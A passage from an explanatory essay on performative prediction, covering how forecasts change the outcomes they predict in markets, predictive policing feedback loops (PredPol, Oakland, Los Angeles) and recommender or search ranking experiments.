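After deployment, traders act on the forecast and push the price against it. If a forecaster predicts cH, the price change becomes

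H − γαcH + noise

Here α is how widely traders have adopted the forecast, and γ is how strongly their trading counteracts the signal. (This γ has nothing to do with the curvature of the loss.) Leaving out the noise, which adds the same amount to both, the bold forecaster's squared loss is (γα)² and the cautious one's is (1 − c′ − c′γα)². The bold forecaster becomes the worse of the two when

γα > (1 − c′)/(1 + c′)

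With c′ = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. Schmitt sets γ at 1.35, so the ranking reverses when α passes 0.6/1.35, or about 0.44. At that point, both forecasters are off by 0.6H. The bold one predicts H when its trading has left 0.4H of the signal, and the cautious one predicts 0.25H when its lighter trading has left 0.85H.

| Adoption (α) | Bold forecaster's loss | Cautious forecaster's loss |
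|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 0.48 |

These losses include noise with a variance of 0.25. The cautious forecaster improves as adoption grows, because its trading pulls the price change down towards its forecast. A historical test covers only the top row.

A firm cannot control α on its own if rivals trade on the same signal. Even if its own orders are too small to move any price, its forecast can fail because many other firms trained similar models on similar data. Schmitt connects this to the crisis of August 2007, when many quantitative funds with similar strategies lost money at the same time, and to findings that patterns in share prices lose predictive power after researchers publish them. Both fit the theorem, but a published pattern would also fade if it was partly a fluke of the old data. Schmitt uses the numerical example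 to illustrate the mechanism, not as evidence about any real market.

### What current data can establish

Once a model is in use, the institution can check whether it is stable by collecting data under present conditions, training the best model on them and seeing whether the deployed model does as well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who describe this check, point out that none exists for optimality, because the institution generally can't tell from current data how any other model would do after its own deployment.

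A new model's performative risk can be split into two parts. The first is its loss on current data, which ordinary learning reduces. The second, called steering, is the change in loss when the model shifts the data to a new distribution. When the test uses current data, this second part is the feedback gap.

In the bank example, switching from the stable forecast of 20% to a forecast of 0% looks like a mistake on current data, because it raises the loss from 0.16 to 0.20. Steering would then lower the loss to 0.10, but the bank's records don't show that.

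Even the check for stability has to wait until after launch, because it uses data that the model itself produced. Before then, test data can't establish either property without some knowledge of how people respond.

### How random variation helps

Schmitt's third theorem, however, shows that if the trader varies the size of its trades at random, the standard method of fitting a line to data recovers β, and therefore the loss after deployment. Random trades don't depend on the market's history, so if prices tend to move more after larger trades, the trades must be the reason. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many observations.

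This result, like the other two, concerns a linear effect over a single step. In real markets, the effect of an order on the price grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order a hundred times larger moves the price about ten times as far. A trader who measured the effect of small orders and extrapolated linearly would overestimate the effect of the large order about tenfold. More observations of small orders would not correct the mistake. A one-step experiment would also miss reactions that build up over months as rivals notice the trades and adapt.

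*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies yes-or-no classification in which the probability of each label shifts in proportion to the classifier's output. It shows that if the size of that shift is known, a classifier's loss after deployment can be estimated from training data collected before deployment. An institution with the right formula for how people react could then compare many candidate models without deploying any of them.

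### Pilots can mislead

Many institutions try a system on a small group first. A pilot produces real reactions, but the people in it may react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how misleading a pilot can be. In one example, a company tests a routing app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the pilot drivers behave as the app predicts, so its forecasts look excellent, but the remaining drivers do the opposite of what it predicts.

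Rodemann and colleagues proved limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on the sample. They assume a bound on how sharply people respond, as in the convergence theorem, but assume nothing about the direction of the response. They use the share of people who reacted in the sample to estimate how many will react in the population. That share doesn't show which way people changed, so the calculation has to allow for the possibility that reactions make the predictions come true in the sample but make them wrong in the population.

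Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the limits with German employment records. Job centres often forecast who will stay unemployed for a long time and offer training to those at highest risk. Among 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or about 3%, had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. From this, the researchers calculated with 95% confidence that if a model were retrained on the changed records, its loss on the original population would exceed its loss on those records by at most about 0.3. Sampling uncertainty accounted for 0.01 of that bound and people's reactions for 0.29.

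That guarantee is loose. The calculation uses logarithmic loss, on which forecasting 50% for everyone scores about 0.69, so a good model could become a poor one without exceeding the limit of 0.3. The records also don't include the predictions that job centres used, so we don't know how many of the 1,816 changes had anything to do with a forecast. For this reason, Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise an illustration.

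More cases make the result of an ordinary test more certain, but here the limit shrinks to zero only if the share of people who react does too. In a partly simulated version, Rodemann and colleagues assigned between 1% and 50% of job seekers to training, which the researchers assumed always worked, and the guarantee weakened as the share grew. They describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. To get the tightest guarantee, they recommend keeping the model fitted before anyone reacted and using the later data to estimate the reactions. However, a retrained model may have a lower loss in practice, even with a weaker guarantee.

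The guarantee also assumes that the pilot group is a random sample, which drivers from a single city are not. The size of the pilot can also matter, because a thousand drivers sent down a side road may find it clear while a hundred thousand would block it, even if every driver reacts the same way.

### What would show that feedback is small?

One could still object that most deployments have little feedback, so ordinary tests work well enough. Schmitt agrees that these tests work well enough when feedback is small, and none of the theorems above implies that feedback is usually large. The objection is clearly right for forecasts that nobody acts on. If a hospital runs a model in the background and shows its output to no one, the output cannot affect any patient.

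For other systems, an argument that feedback is small could start with their reach. Schmitt's version of the bound multiplies how strongly outcomes react to each unit of action by the size of the action, so the gap can be negligible for a complicated model that controls little money and may be large for a crude model that controls a lot. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a measure of reach called performative power, which is the most a firm could change its users' data, on average, through any action available to it. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms that offer identical services have none.

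It is easier to show that a firm's performative power is large than that it is small. An experiment that tests one change to a ranking algorithm gives only a minimum for that power, because an untested change might have moved users further. Even if each firm has little power, the combined effect can still be large when many firms use similar models, as in Schmitt's market.

A direct experiment gives better evidence. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions to people at random before anyone trains a model, and then comparing the outcomes of the two groups. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, their formula for the number of people needed in each group is

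N = 3.84 × (2s − s²)/(2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. For a default rate that rises from 10% to 15%, this comes to about 340 people per group. A rise to 11% needs about 7,200, and a rise to 10.5% about 28,000. These figures are optimistic, since they mark the point where the expected difference only just reaches the threshold. An experiment of that size would miss the effect about half the time, and the customary 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly twice as many people.

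Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small for a given experiment to detect. In their simulations, even 10,000 people per group were too few to detect a difference between two nearly equal rates. A bank that finds no significant effect should ask how large an effect its experiment could have missed. If 10% of borrowers default in both groups and each group has 340 people, the true effect could still be about 4.5 percentage points, which for the 10% forecast means a feedback gap of up to 0.036. With 10,000 per group, the effect could be at most about 0.8 points and the gap about 0.007. If the model passed its test by more than the largest possible gap, the bank has good evidence that this kind of feedback is too small to matter.

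The experiment tests only whether predictions change outcomes. It would not detect applicants who alter their features or a change in who applies. Gower-Winter and Krempl also assume that predictions affect everyone alike. If a high score pushed some borrowers into default and prompted others to save, the two effects could cancel out and the experiment would show no effect. In medicine, assigning predictions at random may be unethical.

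Without an experiment, an institution at least needs to know what people did with the predictions. Wisconsin's education department ran a dropout warning system from 2012 to 2023 that scored middle-school students using more than 40 features. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the department gave schools no firm guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what help students received. If the scores seemed to have no effect on graduation, the department could not tell from its records whether schools had ignored the scores or had offered help that didn't work. The difference matters for forecasting feedback, because schools that ignore the scores today could start acting on them next year.

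The Wisconsin case also shows a weakness in the reply, because dropout warnings are meant to prevent the outcome they predict. If the warnings had little effect on who dropped out, the old accuracy tests would be a good guide to the system's future accuracy, but the warnings would be failing to keep students in school.

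## Do predictive policing systems confirm their own forecasts?

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Most research on how these forecasts affect later records concerns forecasts about places, which police forces use to decide where to send patrols. Officers on patrol may notice offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which makes the forecast look right, or they may deter offenders, which makes it look wrong. Which effect is larger depends on the type of crime and on which records the software learns from.

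### How PredPol chooses where to send patrols

PredPol, a company founded in 2012, was one of the first to sell such software in the United States. Almost sixty American cities used it by 2015, according to Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*. Its algorithm is public because its founders helped to run and publish a field trial with the Los Angeles police. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, explain that the software divides a city into squares of 150 by 150 metres and estimates a crime rate for each. The formula comes from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby:

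rate in a box = μ + sum over past crimes in the box of θω × e^(−ω × days since that crime)

Here μ is the box's background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the extra risk fades. The software fits all three to the last 365 days of records. Suppose, for illustration, that μ is 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds about 0.018 to the rate, nearly doubling it. Ten days after the burglary, the addition falls to about 0.007.

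Each day the software ranked the boxes and mapped the top 20 for each shift, and officers went to them when they had spare time. The formula uses only the type, time and place of recorded crimes, not where officers patrolled, so a crime that an officer came across counts the same as one that a victim phoned in.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. The difference matters for feedback because a burglary victim can call the police wherever the patrols are, while drug possession seldom has a victim to report it and so mostly reaches the records when an officer finds it. In Los Angeles the software learned from burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive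 policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that PredPol has said it does not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations.

### Drug crime in Oakland

In the best-known study of the loop, *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that didn't come from the police. They made the estimate by combining a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey from 2011. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. But the police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents, as elsewhere.

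Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It flagged the places that already had too many arrests for their estimated drug use. Police who followed it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. This part of the study included no feedback, and the algorithm reproduced a skew already in the records.

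To add feedback, the researchers assumed that officers would find more crime where they spent more time. Each time the algorithm targeted a place, the researchers raised the number of crimes observed there by 20% and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. Relative to the rest of the city, the predicted crime rate in targeted places then rose more than it did without the extra crimes.

The 20% was an input, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how strong the loop would be in a real city. It also limits the loop, because no box's record could exceed 1.2 times the real one. The simulated patrols also never deterred anyone. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* answers doubts about the drug-use estimates by pointing out that the loop doesn't depend on them. If police find additional crime wherever the algorithm sends them, even representative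 records will become unrepresentative. That is right, but the argument depends mostly on the assumption that police will find additional crime, which is much less plausible for burglary than for drug possession.

### One officer and two areas

Ensign and colleagues modelled how such a loop would develop with an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

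If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting records and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The officer could therefore patrol for decades without learning that the crime rates are equal.

Now suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. Ensign and colleagues proved that A's share of patrols falls to zero in the long run, although it should be 10/21, or 47.6%. If patrols start out evenly split, 47.6% of new records come from A, which matches the correct share. But once patrols follow that share, only 45.2% of new records come from A, because B now has both more crime per visit and more visits. Every round counts B's higher rate again, which drives A's share toward zero.

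The proof describes only the limit, and convergence to it can be extremely slow. In this urn, A's records grow roughly as the 10/11 power of B's, so the ratio of A's records to B's halves only after B's have grown about 2,000-fold (2¹¹). With rates this close, early luck would matter more than the runaway effect for as long as any police force is likely to use the software. The process is faster when software discards records after a year, as PredPol does, because new records then make up more of what it learns from.

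### Adding residents' reports

Real systems also receive reports, which arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Let w be the weight on reports and 1 − w the weight on discoveries, and assume that both follow the true crime rates. A's share of patrols, x, settles when it equals A's share of the new records. Solving for x gives

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ )

where λ is A's true share of crime, 10/21 here. The quantity κ compares the steadying effect of reports with the pull of discoveries:

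κ = w × (sum of the two reporting rates) / ((1 − w) × (difference between the two discovery rates))

If reports carry half the weight, κ is (0.5 × 0.21)/(0.5 × 0.01), which is 21. Then x = 11 − √(121 − 10), or 46.4%. Other weights give these shares:

| Weight on reports | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
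| 0% | 0% |

Even a modest flow of reports prevents the runaway, and with reports at half weight the error is just over one percentage point. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports never remove the error completely. The error also grows with the difference in crime rates between the areas. If B's rate were 30% instead of 11%, A should get 25% of the patrols but would get only 17.7% with reports at half weight. This is a problem for the software because forecasts are most useful where crime rates differ.

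A system's row in the table depends on the data it learns from. One that learns mostly from burglary reports belongs near the top, and one that learns from drug arrests belongs near the bottom.

### Filtering what the software sees

Ensign and colleagues' remedy filters the data without changing the algorithm. When an officer discovers a crime in one area, the force keeps the record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B. The force keeps one in ten discoveries from A and nine in ten from B. With the same crime rates as before, A adds 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.009 records a day and B adds 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.0099, which restores the true ratio of 10 to 11. Reported crimes don't need the filter, since they don't depend on where the patrols went.

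"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" tests its urn model and filter on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The region with the most incidents had 609 on record, and a region picked at random had 7. The busier region therefore had 99% of the pair's records, but only 61% of their estimated drug use. When the urn learned from unfiltered discoveries, all patrols eventually went to the busier region. With the filter, the patrols settled at about the right share. Over 300 simulated years without the filter, forecasts from PredPol's own algorithm varied widely from one run to the next and didn't settle at the correct share. With the filter, they still fluctuated widely, but around the correct share.

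The filter works only if the force knows which of its records are discoveries. Officers must also visit every area sometimes, because an area they never enter produces no discoveries. This is one reason to send a few patrols to places chosen at random. The most demanding assumption is that officers find crime at its true rate everywhere. If they stop and search more people per visit in A than in B, the filter does not correct for that difference. Ensign and colleagues accept that their remedy may fail when discoveries or reports do not reflect the true crime rates.

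### The Los Angeles trials

Field trials can test the opposite possibility, that patrols prevent the crimes the software forecasts. Mohler and colleagues ran a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately chose boxes on a map to patrol, and officers were given one of the two maps at random. The officers didn't know that there were two kinds of map.

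In the Southwest division, Mohler and colleagues also scored the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had the analyst's map. The boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes on those days (46 of 986) and 3.9% on days when officers patrolled the algorithm's boxes (38 of 981). The researchers expected a fall, because patrols should suppress some crime in the places they visit, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

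Mohler and his colleagues also estimated that patrols guided by the algorithm cut crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week, at average patrol levels. This figure comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time in the boxes, which wasn't assigned at random. Officers visited the boxes when they weren't answering calls, so a day with a lot of crime may have left them less time to patrol. Mohler and Brantingham, another of the researchers, had co-founded PredPol.

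The trial probably could not have detected a self-confirming loop, because the algorithm and the analysts covered the same divisions and used the same police records, so any distortion from patrols would have affected both. A better comparison would set divisions that used the algorithm for many months against similar ones that never used it. After thirty days, 62% of the algorithm's boxes were still on the map, compared with 3% of the analysts'. The trial can't show whether this was because crime was concentrated in those places or because the forecasts were reinforcing themselves.

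In the same trial, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the proportions of arrestees who were Black, Latino or white. The study compared the algorithm with analysts' choices, so it can't show whether the usual pattern of arrests was fair. It also leaves out stops and searches that didn't end in an arrest.

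Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. As a share of recorded crimes, arrests were similar for both sets of boxes in two divisions and lower for the algorithm's in the third, Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%). A weakness of this adjustment is that patrols that uncovered extra crime would raise both recorded crimes and arrests. Still, the arrests themselves could not feed back into the forecasts, because the software didn't learn from them. The researchers say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or offences that officers have discretion to pursue.

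A trial in Pittsburgh suggests that patrols don't always discover much crime. Akpinar and colleagues report that 20,000 patrols of forecast hot spots there led to four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in short-lived hot spots and 24% in long-lasting ones. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistically significant reduction in crime.

### Different crimes, opposite effects

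Jabri got closer to measuring how a forecast changes the records by using a change to the forecasts in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. On 20 November 2019, its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in their PredPol forecasts. The software kept calculating boxes from the old list of crimes, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers saw before the change with similar, unseen boxes from after it, adjusting for past crime in each place.

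Showing a box to officers reduced recorded serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, nearly 30% of the average. Crime did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes. Traffic incidents appeared to rise, but the evidence was weak. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the forecasts use.

Another of her results is the clearest sign of a self-confirming channel in a working system. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, as large as the average number of such calls. She suggests that residents may report shots more readily when police are nearby, or that officers may hear the shots themselves. PredPol used these calls among its records in that jurisdiction, so a forecast could help produce the data that supported the next one. But the fall in serious crime was five or six times as large, so the overall effect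 on the software's inputs was probably self-negating.

Jabri had no data on where officers went, and she measured the effect on each shift, not the result of many rounds of forecasting and retraining. A loop that built up over years could have different effects. Simulations have not yet filled this gap. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses crime data from Baltimore, leaves out any effect of police presence on crime. It notes that in longer runs, a few days of high crime in other neighbourhoods might reverse the direction of the systems' bias.

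### Reports can mislead without a loop

Developers of these systems have responded to the Oakland study by saying that their systems rely on victims' reports. Akpinar and colleagues tested how much that helps by simulating crime in Bogotá, Colombia, where a survey had measured both crime and reporting in each of 19 districts. Between 13% and 33% of victims went to the police, depending on the district. The researchers simulated six years of crime, trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes, and had it choose the 50 square kilometres with the highest forecasts each day.

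In Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported the crime, the model predicted on average 20.4% as many hot spots as there were. In Kennedy, where 28% reported it, the model predicted 126.1% as many. A place in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as a place in Kennedy before the model would flag it. Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the district totals closer to the truth, but the model still often picked the wrong places within a district.

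The simulated patrols did not affect crime or reporting, so this study could not have found a feedback loop. It found a lasting error that occurs without one. In the urn model, if the force allocated patrols using reports alone, two areas with equal crime but reporting rates of 13% and 28% would get 32% and 68% of the patrols. The filter would not correct this because it only removes discoveries.

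### Who uses these systems, and what the law covers

In a 2014 survey of American police departments, 38% said they already used predictive policing and 70% expected to introduce it within two to five years, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. In California, where the predictive policing company PredPol was based, Oakland turned down its software, Milpitas cut ties with it in 2014, and Richmond later cancelled its contract. These cities mostly doubted whether a correct forecast helps to prevent a crime. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

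Outside analyses have mostly examined which neighborhoods the forecasts target. Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino Neighborhoods* (2021) is one example. Disproportionate targeting matters to residents, but it doesn't by itself reveal a feedback loop, because unequal starting records, unequal reporting and real differences in crime could each produce it. To find a loop, an auditor would need several years of forecasts, patrol logs and crime records, including the source of each record.

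Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Systems that support a human assessment are exempt if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A system like Chicago's "heat list", which named about 400 people as likely to be involved in violence, might fall under the ban, but a court would have to decide whether its scores rested solely on profiling. The ban doesn't cover maps of high-risk areas, because they make no prediction about a particular person. Nearly all the research on feedback loops in policing is about such maps.

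### What the accuracy tests measured

Before deployment, a police force can test this software by hiding the latest crime records and checking how many of them it forecasts. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but officers spend 90% of their time in one of them, and crimes are recorded only when officers discover them. The records will then split 90:10, so a model that forecasts that split will pass the test and one that forecasts the true 50:50 split will fail. If the force adopts the 90:10 model and patrols in proportion, the new records will split 90:10 again. The model is wrong about crime, but its feedback gap is zero because, like the stable models described earlier, it produces data that match its forecasts.

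In Oakland, a test against past drug records would have measured how well the algorithm forecast where police would record drug crime, so Lum and Isaac describe such software as predicting future policing. In Bogotá, the same kind of test would have measured how well a model forecast crime reports, and a model could have scored well while missing most of the hot spots in Usaquén.

The Los Angeles test came closer to measuring crime, because victims supplied most of the records. Its result of 4.7% also predicted the later 3.9% reasonably well. But the police bought the software to prevent burglaries, and a test on old records could not show whether their patrols would do that. If patrols do prevent crime, the share of crimes inside the boxes should drop after deployment. If the share rises instead, the force should check whether its officers are recording more of what they find there.

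## Do recommender systems change what users want, and can they learn to?

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each person, and in what order. Most large platforms rank items by predicted engagement, such as clicks, shares and viewing time. People can click only on what the ranking shows them, and their clicks become training data for the next ranking. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give this as an example of self-fulfilling prediction. If a site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. They also compare a performatively stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give a reason to change it.

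### Three changes that look alike in click data

Suppose a video site changes its ranking, and the share of clicks going to political videos rises from 30% to 45%. At least three explanations fit the site's records.

- Exposure changed. Political videos moved to the top of the page and people clicked on what was there, but their tastes stayed the same.
- Preferences changed. After weeks of political videos, people want more of them.
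- The set of users changed. Say the site had 100 equally active users, of whom 80 gave politics 20% of their clicks and 20 gave it 70%. If 60 of the less political users leave, the remaining 40 give politics 45% of their clicks, although nobody's habits have changed.

The site could tell these apart by bringing back the old ranking and comparing each person's clicks with that person's own earlier clicks. If only one of the three changes had occurred, it would see the following:

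| What changed | Politics' share under the old ranking | Each remaining user, compared with their own past |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Back to 30% | Same |
| Preferences | Still 45% | More political |
| Set of users | Still 45% | Same |

In the terms used earlier, a change in preferences is concept shift and a change in the set of users is covariate shift. Exposure resembles the bank's problem with rejected applicants, because the site has no data on what people would have done with videos it didn't show them. An exposure effect ends when the ranking changes back, but a change in preferences may last.

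### Simulated users whose tastes never change

Exposure alone can make people behave more alike. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user picked one item, never the same one twice. Users chose the item with the highest value of

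appeal to the user × (position in the list)^(−0.8)

The second factor roughly matches how clicks fall with rank on real sites. It is 1 for the first item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if it appeals to them more than six times as much.

The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender. One ranks items by popularity, one matches items' tags to a user's profile, one uses the choices of the user's friends, and one (matrix factorization) infers hidden tastes from all users' past choices. For comparison, they ran a random ordering and an ideal ordering based on each item's true value to each user.

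To measure similarity, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user whom the recommender treated as most similar, then divided the number of items both had picked by the number either had picked. If two people pick ten items each and have five in common, the result is 5/15, or 33%. People with similar tastes should often pick the same things, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal ordering produced.

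When each recommender was trained only once, after 50 rounds, users became slightly too similar and then gradually returned to the ideal level of similarity. When the recommenders were retrained every round, all four made users more alike than the ideal ordering did. This excess similarity kept growing as retraining continued, but the items users picked were no more valuable to them. The users who got the least value were generally the ones who had become most like their nearest neighbour.

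Chaney and colleagues simulated users with fixed tastes and found that retraining a recommender can still make their behaviour converge. Someone who saw only the clicks might conclude that tastes were converging. Because tastes were held fixed, the simulation can't show that recommenders change what people want.

The same loop distorts tests before deployment. Engineers often test a new recommender by hiding some past clicks and checking how well it predicts them, but users made those clicks while choosing from an older recommender's lists. The test therefore favours new systems that resemble the old one. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film site whose public data many researchers use. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, which infers people's tastes from the behaviour of similar users, so other collaborative-filtering systems will probably do well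 on its data. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence could make users' choices more valuable and less alike.

### How much position changes clicks

Outside a simulation, a researcher can measure the effect of exposure by changing what people see at random. *An engine not a camera*, a study of online search by Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), does this to estimate performative power, the measure of a firm's reach mentioned earlier. Written as a formula, it is

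performative power = max over a in A of [ average over users u of E|z(a₀, u) − z(a, u)| ]

Here a₀ is what the platform does now, A is the set of other things it could do, and z is whatever outcome the investigator cares about. The vertical bars mean that a change in either direction counts.

In the search study, each search counts as a "user", and z is 1 if the person clicks the result that the search engine ranked first and 0 otherwise. The researchers couldn't alter Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page before it appeared. It picked an arrangement at random for each search, took about 40 milliseconds and never added anything to the page. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, nearly all of them on Google.

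| Arrangement | Clicks on the result Google placed first |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43% |
| Swapped with the second result | 24% |
| Swapped with the third result | 16% |

Moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 44%, and moving it down two places reduced them by 63%. The 27-percentage-point difference in average click rate means that Google's performative power over this outcome is at least 0.27. The true figure could be higher even for this one swap, because in a comparison of averages, people who become more likely to click offset those who become less likely to.

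The extension could also hide adverts and Google's product boxes. On pages that normally had a product box, showing the adverts and boxes and moving the top result down one place together reduced clicks on that result by 66%. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for similar conduct, after finding that Google had demoted rival shopping-comparison sites and given its own service a prominent box.

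Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how the result could be used in such a case. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's referrals come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and the average loss of clicks in those positions is 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

The effect of position is sometimes smaller in absolute terms. *Performative Power* (2022), by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, applies the same reasoning to an earlier study of search adverts. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing, a 21% increase on the second slot's click rate of 2.3%.

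In every ordering of the search results, the top result got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable. Retraining a search engine on raw clicks would therefore confirm whichever order it already used. Clicks still contain some information about quality, because Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than its second or third choice got when placed there. To recover that information, an engineer has to correct for position, which is easier if some of the orderings were random.

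The researchers had personally contacted all 85 participants, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The design also isolates the effect of exposure, because each search got its own random arrangement and nobody saw a consistently altered ranking for long enough to develop a new habit.

### Experiments on social media feeds

To find out whether a ranking changes the people who see it, researchers have to keep it in place for longer and measure something other than clicks. Most such experiments have looked at affective polarization, or hostility towards supporters of the opposing political party. A common measure is the "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 to 100 degrees on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group.

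*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence, and the researchers classed posts with at least four signs as hostile. These posts made up about 11% of what participants saw. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more for others, while comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds.

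| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the study | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen, relative to comparison group | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The researchers estimate that each effect equals at least three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because the two interventions moved people in opposite directions, as expected, and 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

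People also reported less anger and sadness while reading feeds with fewer hostile posts, and more while reading feeds with extra ones. These differences were about 4 to 5 points out of 100 and had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers found no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked or shared posts.

In a larger and longer study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to either the ordinary feeds or one of five new rankings, most of which other researchers had proposed in a competition. One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another also moved insults and outrage down. The others added news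 from reliable sources, posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

Averaged over all five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. An overall index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, though users reported slightly worse experiences. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

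Other large experiments, cited by Stray and colleagues, found no effect on polarization. On Facebook and Instagram, researchers brought back chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. On X, Gauthier and colleagues switched people between chronological and algorithmic feeds. One possible reason for the difference is that Piccardi and Stray's teams selected posts by their content, while these changes affected hostile and harmless posts alike.

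Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that the content of a feed can change political feelings a little. They are weaker evidence about whether feeds change what people want to see, because someone could come to dislike the other party more without wanting to read about it more. A direct test would give both groups the same ranking at the end of the experiment and compare what they clicked on. Piccardi and colleagues' ten-day design had no such final stage.

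### What short experiments miss

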